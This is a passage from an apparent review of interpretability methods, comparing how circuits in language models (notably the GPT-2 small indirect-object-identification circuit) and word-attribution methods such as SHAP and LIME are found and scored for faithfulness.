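|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", just after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Produce a similar signal by attending to "went", using what the previous token heads left there |
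| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The negative name movers make the right answer less probable. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

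The 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads. If each head at each position counts separately, the circuit is 1.1% of the total, since most of its heads matter at a single position. When the other heads were replaced by their average outputs, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly, when they removed all three name movers at once to check for any similar heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over, and the researchers classed the eight with the largest direct effect as backups. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, while the others behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the model so that it learns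 to work without them.

Removing a component therefore shows how the model performs without it, which may differ from what the component contributes when present. Someone who tested the name movers only by removing them would conclude that they hardly matter. Removing one head at a time understates the total effect when there are backups, whereas deleting one word at a time overstated it in the invented three-word example.

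The circuit also does not explain what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues kept all the MLPs in place in their experiments and left their role to future work.

### Automating the search

This search required many separate experiments and a researcher's judgement at each step. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which automates the choice of connections. ACDC starts with the whole graph and tests one connection at a time by replacing its value with the one from the corrupt run. It removes the connection if this changes the output probabilities by less than a set threshold, and otherwise restores it. In one result for the IOI task, ACDC found nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. These nine came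 from three of the seven groups and were enough to complete the task, but ACDC missed the other 17 heads. A researcher also still has to work out what the heads do.

The threshold largely determines how big the circuit is. Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds and found that moving one step up or down from their chosen value changed the circuits' size by a factor of two to three. Testing connections one by one is also slow. Their experiments took about 736 GPU hours and produced 75 circuits in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

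Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the connections at once. It uses gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. EAP multiplies the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupt values to estimate what patching would do. Hanna and colleagues, who credit the method to Neel Nanda, explain that it takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients. The number of runs and backward passes is the same for 32,491 connections as for ten.

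EAP's estimate fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose a connection's value is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupt run, and the logit difference equals this value up to 2 and stays at 2 above that. Patching the connection would lower the logit difference from 2 to 0. But the gradient at a value of 4 is zero, so EAP scores the connection zero.

Hanna and colleagues' solution comes from integrated gradients, the method for scoring words. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. For the connection from component u to component v, the score is

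score(u → v) = (aᵤ′ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥ L( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) )

where aᵤ is the output of u in the clean run and aᵤ′ its output in the corrupt run. The lists of numbers that represent the two prompts' tokens are x and x′. L is the quantity to explain with its sign reversed (here, minus the logit difference), and ∇ᵥ is its gradient with respect to the input of v. The sum runs over k from 1 to m. A positive score means that patching the connection should lower the logit difference.

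Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If the value in the example moves evenly from 0 to 4, the five blends put it at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient of the logit difference is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this average by the difference of 4 gives a score of 1.6, which is much closer to the true effect of 2. More steps would bring the score even closer.

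EAP-IG depends on the model's response to blended prompts that aren't sentences. Partway along the path, the second name is a mixture of "John" and "Sally" that matches no word in the model's vocabulary. LIME and SHAP have a similar problem, because they depend on the model's response to half-deleted sentences.

The simplest way to turn the scores into a circuit is to keep the connections whose scores are largest in absolute value. Keeping only large positive scores would drop components like the negative name movers, which are part of how the model works. Hanna and colleagues prefer a greedy search because it gave them more accurate circuits. It starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring connection that leads into the circuit built so far. Finally, they remove any component left with no incoming or no outgoing connections. They aimed for circuits that recover at least 85%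 of the model's performance with 1–2% of its connections.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits matched or outperformed EAP's, though circuits based on actual patching sometimes beat both. But on a copying task, Makou and colleagues found that in models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. They point out that keeping the top-scoring connections can leave disconnected pieces, which the greedy search is designed to avoid. The selection rule may therefore explain part of the difference. They also note that EAP-IG had the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for methods of this kind.

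EAP-IG is fast, but it scores each connection separately, whereas Shapley values average over combinations. If two connections can each compensate for the loss of the other, both can get low scores.

### Circuits for a single prompt

SHAP and LIME explain one prompt, whereas ACDC and EAP-IG usually average over many. Researchers can also run EAP-IG on a single prompt, but the resulting circuit does not necessarily fit that prompt well. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) found that, with 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small, circuits for single IOI prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while a circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65% of its overall performance. The figures may not be fully comparable, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out over a dataset.

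Wu and Barez give two reasons for the poor result. Gradients on a single prompt are noisy, so unimportant connections sometimes get high scores. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. The scores also don't account for how connections work together, which affects both kinds of circuit but may do less harm after averaging.

To solve this, they write nine paraphrases of the prompt, compute EAP-IG scores for the original and each paraphrase, and build a circuit from each set of scores. Then they run all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the one whose output is closest to the full model's. For IOI, they use nine other prompts from the dataset as the paraphrases. Building a single circuit from the average of the ten sets of scores didn't help.

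They tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and 386,713 connections. Circuits with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question. Plain EAP-IG needed 200,000 connections, or 51.7%, to do as well. Small circuits for these questions therefore exist but are hard to find.

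The best of ten circuits might reproduce the output for one prompt by luck. Wu and Barez offer some evidence against this. For one IOI prompt, they limited the circuits for the prompt, its paraphrases and the whole dataset to 500 connections each, and found that all of them shared 66. They also tested sentences in which GPT-2 small is strongly biased toward "he" or "she" after the name of a profession. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many, they identified gender-related features in the best and worst circuit for each of 32 sentences. Switching off the features from the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. This suggests that circuits with better scores contain more of the features that affect the output, but the test covers only one kind of sentence in one small model.

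Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, does not need the second prompt. It begins with the components that directly affect the answer. For each head among them, it finds which earlier outputs would have to be removed for the head to stop attending where it does. It then repeats the search for the heads that produced those outputs. Their IOI circuits in GPT-2 small averaged 85 nodes and 154 connections, and tracing each one took a single run of the model. However, the method is designed to explain why heads attend where they do, which is only part of what a model computes.

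In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues took another approach, attribution graphs whose nodes are features of a replacement model. These graphs also explain one prompt at a time. The replacement uses cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to imitate the model's MLP layers with only a few active features at a time. Wu and Barez acknowledge that this gives a finer-grained picture than a graph of whole heads and MLPs, but they object that the replacement is expensive to train and often fails to reproduce the original model's activations, so the graph may show steps that the original doesn't take. LIME's linear model can also fail to match the model it approximates.

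### How much the circuit depends on the prompts

A circuit found from a sample of prompts is an estimate, and another sample could give a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues this and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain or stable their circuits are. Several studies from 2026 measured how much the circuits change.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Circuits found with their own variant of EAP-IG overlapped between samples at least as much as those found with the original. The variant multiplies each gradient by how much the connection's value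 changes over that step of the path, while EAP-IG gives every step the same weight. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method and can be reduced.

Changing the wording had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is". In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The IOI circuits also varied with the template. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because there is no limit to how the task can be phrased.

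Low overlap doesn't prove that the model works differently, though, because two different sets of connections might do the same job. A stronger test is to run the circuit found on one kind of prompt on another kind. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 136 pairs of prompt sets in three models. Both sets in a pair posed the same task but differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, such as IOI prompts with two people and with three. A transfer failed if the circuit from the other set did worse than the set's own circuit by more than the measurement noise.

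| Result | All 136 pairs | The 21 IOI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other set | 43 | 3 |
| Only one of the two circuits works on the other set | 86 | 14 |
| Neither circuit works on the other set | 7 | 4 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven IOI pairs transferred in both directions. One-way transfer is harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be different and partly overlap.

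Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a good score can combine different mechanisms. They tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, adding numbers and tracking which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. A researcher could not have learned from the scores alone that this circuit combined two mechanisms. The same could happen within one task if its prompts call for different mechanisms, as the IOI prompts may.

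Makou and colleagues found contrary evidence using a task in which a model copies a word from earlier in a random sequence. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. The 75 circuits they found in five Pythia models had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs with words of the same frequency. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When they trained small models to follow two different rules, the same tests did detect a difference, so weak tests are unlikely to explain the main result.

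The two studies are compatible because Rai and colleagues changed the form of the task, while Makou and colleagues changed only the words in it. For IOI, this suggests that swapping "Mary" for a rarer name should matter less than rewriting the sentence. So a circuit found on other prompts could probably also be compared with SHAP scores for the Mary prompt, if those prompts share its template and order of names.

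The circuit also depends on the method used to find it. On the same six tasks and five models as before, Li and Subramani ran both EAP-IG and RelP, a method that replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. If a circuit from one of these methods conflicts with SHAP's explanation, it may also conflict with the other method's circuit.

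## How faithfulness is measured for words and for circuits

When SHAP and a circuit seem to give conflicting explanations of a prediction, researchers need to check each one against the model. They have no true explanation to compare it with, so they usually remove the parts included in the explanation, or everything except those parts, and run the model again. Researchers use this kind of intervention for both words and circuits but calculate the results differently, so the same score can be excellent on one scale and terrible on another.

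### Removing the cited words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two measures that have since become standard. Both start from m(x), the probability the model gives its own prediction on the full text x. If r stands for the words an explanation cites, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the cited words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the cited words are kept, so a low value is good. This name is confusing because a high "sufficiency" means the words were not sufficient. Either value can be negative if the model becomes more confident after the removal. Neither measure uses the correct answer, so both meet one of Jacovi and Goldberg's conditions for a test of faithfulness.

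Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can be computed for the invented three-word example by using logit differences in place of probabilities. The full prompt has a logit difference of 3. Without "Mary" it is −1, so the comprehensiveness of "Mary" is 4. With "Mary" as the only one of the three words, it is 1, so the sufficiency is 2. The second "John" has a comprehensiveness of 3 and a sufficiency of 4, and the first "John" has 2 and 4. "Mary" is therefore the best single word to cite on both measures, with the highest comprehensiveness and the lowest sufficiency. Citing the second "John" as well as "Mary" leaves the values at 4 and 2, even though the second "John" adds 3 to the logit difference when the other two words are present.

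SHAP and LIME score every word, so the evaluator must choose how many words count as cited. DeYoung and colleagues took as many top-scoring words as human annotators had marked on average in each dataset. A deletion curve avoids a single cut-off by showing how the output changes as words are removed, from highest score to lowest. If the ranking is good, the output falls early. DeYoung and colleagues summarised the curve by averaging the drop after removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and they averaged sufficiency over the same percentages.

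In the three-word example, removing "Mary" and then the second "John" leaves a logit difference of −1 after each removal, an average drop of 4. Removing the first "John" and then the second leaves 1 after each removal, an average drop of 2. But the Shapley values, the unweighted fit, the fit with LIME's weights and single deletion all rank the three words in the same order, so they have the same deletion curve, even though their scores for "Mary" range from 2 to 4. Because a deletion curve tests only the ranking, it can't show whether SHAP or LIME gives better sizes for the scores.

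DeYoung and colleagues tested the measures on LIME, attention weights, simple gradients and random scores. Most of the text classifiers they used were built on BERT, an early language model from Google. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On film reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores, and its sufficiency was 0.093, against 0.330. On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME's advantage in sufficiency was much smaller, at 0.389 against 0.487. They did not test SHAP, and they call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

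### The share of the output a circuit recovers

The usual test of a circuit keeps it intact and ablates the rest of the model, so it corresponds to sufficiency. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit is the circuit's average logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Newer work also subtracts what is left when every component is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define

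faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with all its components ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the ablated model 0 and the circuit 2.8, the faithfulness is 0.8. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

Values can exceed 1. For example, a circuit without the negative name movers, the heads that lower the logit of the right name, might favour "Mary" more strongly than the full GPT-2 small does. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding all the parts that affect it, including those that hurt performance. They propose a separate score for each.

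Both scores come from a curve that shows faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, and another's have 0.5 over half the range and 1.5 over the other half. Both methods have a CPR of 1, but the first has a CMD of 0 and the second has a CMD of 0.5.

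Circuits with up to 2% of the connections hardly affect either score, because the area is measured over the proportion of connections and these sizes cover only a fiftieth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 2% and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03. EAP-IG had the same score for GPT-2 small on the IOI task. That score therefore doesn't show that circuits with 1–2% of the connections, the size Hanna and colleagues aimed for, are faithful.

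### Which methods led the benchmark

MIB covers four tasks (IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions) and four language models of up to eight billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues found that Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. Patching every connection individually, which EAP-IG only approximates, was slightly better for GPT-2 small on IOI and far worse for Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the worse result. Individual patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

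They also trained a small model to solve IOI with a known circuit, so that they could check the methods against the right answer. They measured this with ROC-AUC, where 1 is perfect. EAP-IG scored 0.71, plain EAP with average values as replacements scored 0.78, and a variant of EAP-IG that blends the components' activations instead of the input scored 0.81. EAP-IG led the benchmark but was therefore not the best at finding the one circuit known for certain, though this is a single small model.

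Three teams entered the circuit-finding track of the benchmark's 2025 competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD. They dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts, fixed the proportion of connections with positive scores, and replaced the greedy search with an exact optimisation. Mondorf and colleagues had the strongest CPR results, but they entered only the two smallest models. They averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a fourth method that learns which connections to prune. The scores below are for the IOI task.

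| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |

Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.75, the score a method gets if its circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues' lead on CMD didn't hold in every test. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, their method scored 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

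A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' logit differences were, on average, more than twice the full model's. Such a circuit performs the task very well but describes GPT-2 small's behavior poorly. The same circuits can't also have a CMD of 0.03, because if faithfulness averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. The CPR and CMD columns must therefore describe different circuits built from the same connection scores, presumably by keeping the most positive scores for CPR and the largest absolute scores for CMD. Citing a method's two results together can wrongly suggest that a single circuit achieved both.

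### Why the normalised score fails on single prompts

Comparing a circuit with SHAP or LIME requires a circuit score for one prompt, and the division causes problems when the score is calculated on a single prompt. Wu and Barez give three examples from multiple-choice questions about marketing, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They measure the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

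| Question | Full model | Full model, corrupted prompt | Circuit | Normalised faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, corrupting the prompt changes the model's output by only 0.12. The circuit differs from the model by 0.14, and dividing by such a small number turns this into a score of 2.15. On question 2, the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the original, so the divisor is negative. The circuit does worse than the model on either prompt, yet it appears to recover 132% of the performance. On question 3, the model is still fairly confident of the right answer after the corruption and the circuit is not, so the score falls to −1.57. (The outputs in the table are rounded, so recomputing the scores from them gives slightly different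 results.)

Wu and Barez replace this score with normalised deviation faithfulness, or NDF. For a prompt q and its corrupted version q′,

NDF = 1 − min( | [L(model, q) − L(circuit, q)] / [L(model, q) − L(model, q′)] |, 1 )

where L is the output being measured. The fraction equals 1 minus the normalised faithfulness, so NDF is 1 when the normalised score is 1 and falls equally for values above and below it. A score of 1.32 is 0.32 too high and becomes 0.68. Anything below 0 or above 2 becomes 0.

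The limits stop a few extreme prompts from dominating an average, but they also remove information. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both have an NDF of 0, although the first missed the model's output by 0.14 and the second by 1.09. NDF still divides by the effect of the corruption, so it penalizes circuits heavily on prompts where that effect is small.

### Text the model was never trained on

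These tests share a weakness with SHAP and LIME. Deleting a word may lower the model's output because the word mattered, or only because the model handles broken sentences poorly.

One solution is to train a model on the damaged inputs, as in ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. DeYoung and colleagues note that ROAR retrains the model for each fraction of the input removed, while their own deletion curves reuse the existing model. Because the retrained model has been trained on inputs with gaps, a fall in its accuracy is less likely to come from the gaps being unfamiliar. However, it isn't the model that made the prediction being explained. A classifier that relied on "gorgeous" to recognise favourable film reviews might learn to rely on "witty" once "gorgeous" is gone, and its accuracy would then be poor evidence about the original classifier. Retraining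 a language model for every fraction and every explanation method would also take a great deal of computation.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model alone and vary the removal rule. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either delete the others or replace them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, avoiding any that give away the answer. Then they calculate how much of the prediction survives:

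retention = [s(kept words) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

where s is the model's score for its prediction. This has the same form as circuit faithfulness. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, and 0.50 with no text at all. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If other words fill the gaps, the score is 0.61 and the retention 0.39.

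They then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the cited tokens beat, so about 50% means the explanation is no better than chance. They tested attention weights and gradients as explanations for seven language models on four English datasets. For one Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two rules gave 77.3% and 77.5%. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the rule moved attention's win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence. But on long film reviews, most models had higher win rates with replacement than with deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review.

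With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 worse than random, but three were above 48%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Comparing explanations with random sets is still useful. In 120 separate tests, which scored the steps of a model's written reasoning instead of words, a raw ERASER score and the win rate disagreed 53 times, and in 49 of those only the ERASER score was favourable. One model had a comprehensiveness of 0.96 but a win rate of 36%, so removing random steps usually did more damage than removing the cited ones.

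Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results under at least two removal rules and treating disagreement between the results as uncertainty about the explanation. This seems right for SHAP and LIME too, but both methods already use a removal rule to compute their scores. If the test deletes words and SHAP's scores also came from deleting words, SHAP has an advantage over a method that used a different rule.

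The number of words removed also affects measured faithfulness. Some tests avoid a cut-off by scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then keeping each word with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this favours methods whose scores are high on average, because more of the text is kept. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had the second-best sufficiency of eight methods, 0.132 (higher is better). Integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a sufficiency of 0.089.

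Huang and Chan solve this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected proportion of words. Scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, keep half the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, which keep about 30% without changing the ranking. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency of the nine methods in both models tested. On the matching test of comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the other eight methods in Llama and two in Mistral. Either those methods are poor or the test still doesn't separate real explanations from random ones very well. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the partly erased inputs may still differ from natural text. They didn't test SHAP or LIME.

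### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

Ablating part of a model, by setting a head's output to zero or to an average, also gives later components a value that probably no real prompt produces. Patching instead uses values that the model produces, which Mueller and colleagues count as an advantage. But the combination of activations is still artificial, because some come from a sentence about John and others from one about Sally.

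In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested the IOI circuit in several ways to see how much the 87% figure depended on Wang and colleagues' choices.

- Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%.
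- Replacing activations with values from a single other prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with an average, although for connections the difference wasn't statistically significant.
- Ablating components at every position, instead of respecting the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the score.
- The score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the average activations.
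- Prompts that begin "When John and Mary" scored higher than those that begin "When Mary and John".

The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 2 on both. The averages are 2.5 and 2, so the circuit recovers 80%. If we divide first, the circuit recovers 50% on one prompt and 200% on the other, an average of 125%. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they divided first.

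Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes would be expected when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, as in Wu and Barez's first question. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. A score of 87% for the task is therefore weak evidence that the circuit explains the Mary prompt, which is what SHAP and LIME try to explain.

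Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit described as connections at certain positions should be tested at the level of connections and positions. Other choices depend on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues say that setting activations to zero is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If the circuit only needs to explain how the model chooses between names, replacing activations with their average values is better, because the averages preserve the information that a name comes next.

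Miller and colleagues write that "the ablation partly determines the task", and they demonstrate this on a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program, so its workings are fully known. The model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Patching that connection from another input changes nothing, so the patching-based circuit leaves it out, but setting it to zero destroys the position information, so the zero-based circuit includes it. An earlier evaluation had used the zero-based circuit as the right answer for three search methods that relied on patching, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the patching-based circuit instead and made all three methods work on connections, each method recovered it perfectly.

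### Circuits that do the task in another way

A circuit can also get a good score by doing something the full model doesn't do. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, then pruned them to find small circuits. A 2026 replication confirmed that these models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary ones and that the circuits look easy to interpret, but it also produced evidence that the circuits don't match the models they come from.

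In one test, a circuit of about ten nodes was enough to complete sentences such as "when Leo ran" with the right pronoun. The researcher then replaced the correct pronouns with nonsense answers, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, using about 30 nodes. There is no reason to expect the original model to contain a mechanism for this task, so pruning must have assembled one from parts that normally do something else.

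Another circuit for the real pronoun task left out a step in which one of the full model's attention heads attends from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned version, the same head attends equally to every word, but the circuit still works because the remaining nodes respond strongly only to names. A third test used a simplified form of IOI in which the two names always had different genders, so a model could find the right pronoun by choosing the opposite of the one that fits the second name. Many of the circuits relied on this shortcut and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right on 81% of those prompts.

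Pruning of this kind is more prone to the problem than EAP-IG, because it is trained to select nodes that do well on the task, while EAP-IG only ranks connections by their estimated effects in the full model. But choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate circuits, as Wu and Barez do, is also a form of optimisation. CMD and NDF penalise a circuit that outperforms the model, but CPR does not. None of the three can detect a circuit that produces the model's output in a different way, unless the test includes prompts where the two ways give different answers.

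### Scores that share a name

The table lists the main measures. Researchers have also applied ERASER's two measures to attention heads, so you can't always tell from a measure's name whether words or heads were removed.

| Measure | Unit | Removal rule | Normalisation | Good value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (ERASER) | Words | Delete the cited words | None | High |
| Sufficiency (ERASER) | Words | Delete all other words | None | Low |
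| Retention (ICE) | Words | Delete the other words or replace them with words from other texts | Full text minus empty text | High, and above random sets |
| Circuit faithfulness | Components or connections | Replace activations outside the circuit with zero, an average or values from another prompt | Usually full model minus fully ablated model | 1 |
| CPR | Circuits of many sizes | Usually values from another prompt | As for circuit faithfulness, then the area under the curve | High, with no upper limit |
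| CMD | Circuits of many sizes | Usually values from another prompt | As for circuit faithfulness, then the distance from 1 | 0 |
| NDF | Connections, for one prompt | Values from the corrupted prompt | Original minus corrupted prompt, limited to 0–1 | 1 |

Some of these differences are easy to remove. In the three-word example, "Mary" has a sufficiency of 2 out of a total of 3, so "Mary" alone retains a third of the logit difference. That fraction is on the same scale as the IOI circuit's 87%, but the higher figure doesn't show that the circuit is the more faithful explanation, because the two tests remove different things. The test of "Mary" removes words from the prompt and leaves the model whole, while the test of the circuit removes parts of the model and leaves the prompt whole. Even a 100% recovery by a circuit wouldn't show which words mattered, and the same recovery by a set of words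 wouldn't show which heads the model used.

The two tests also remove different amounts of information. Replacing activations with their averages preserves the information that a name comes next. Deleting "John" from a prompt removes the name, the fact that a name stood there, and the original positions of the words after it. The scores would be more comparable if both tests swapped in the same replacement name and measured the same output, although one would still count words and the other connections.

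## What theory says about comparing the two

Tests on words and tests on circuits remove different things, but the methods that produce the explanations are closely related. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that scoring words and scoring components use the same techniques on different objects. If they are right, some circuit methods may share weaknesses with SHAP.

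### The same techniques on different objects

Zhang and colleagues sort the methods into three groups. Some change or remove something and measure the effect, some use gradients, and some fit a linear model. Each group contains methods for input features and methods for components:

| Technique | Scores for words | Scores for components |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | SHAP | Neuron Shapley |
| Linear approximation | LIME | COAR |
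| Gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | Attribution path patching, EAP-IG |

Neuron Shapley treats a model's neurons, instead of the words, as the players. COAR fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which components are missing, much as LIME does with words. EAP-IG adapts integrated gradients to connections, so it belongs in the last row of Zhang and colleagues' table, although the table doesn't include it.

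Shapley values, which SHAP uses to score input features, can also help circuit analysis credit redundant attention heads. When either of two heads can supply the name "Mary", removing one at a time gives both a score of zero. If the logit difference is 3 with one or both heads and 0 with neither, each head's Shapley value is 1.5, the average of the 3 it adds when it joins first and the 0 it adds when it joins second. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ subsets, so in practice researchers would have to sample them.

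The table in the paper also lacks any component method based on second-order gradients, which can measure how two features act together, or on game-theoretic values other than Shapley's.

However, the argument covers only the scoring of heads. A circuit also includes the connections between heads, and it usually comes with a description of what each head does. SHAP and LIME have no counterpart to that description.

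### Shapley values inside an attention head

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, apply Shapley's formula within a single attention head. The players are the head's query, key and value, and a player that is "absent" takes its activation from the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one. To define the payoff, they run the two possible answers through the model on their own and subtract one final internal state from the other. This gives a direction that separates the answers, and the payoff S is how far the head's output points that way. The query's share is

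φ_Q = 1/3 [S_Q − S_∅] + 1/6 [S_QK − S_K] + 1/6 [S_QV − S_V] + 1/3 [S_QKV − S_KV]

where the subscripts show which players come from the clean prompt. Eight mixtures of clean and corrupted activations are enough to compute all three shares exactly.

For example, suppose the payoff is 2 when the query and value are both clean, 1 when only the query is clean, and 0 when the query is corrupted, and that the key makes no difference. The query gets 1.5, the value 0.5 and the key 0, which add up to the head's total of 2.

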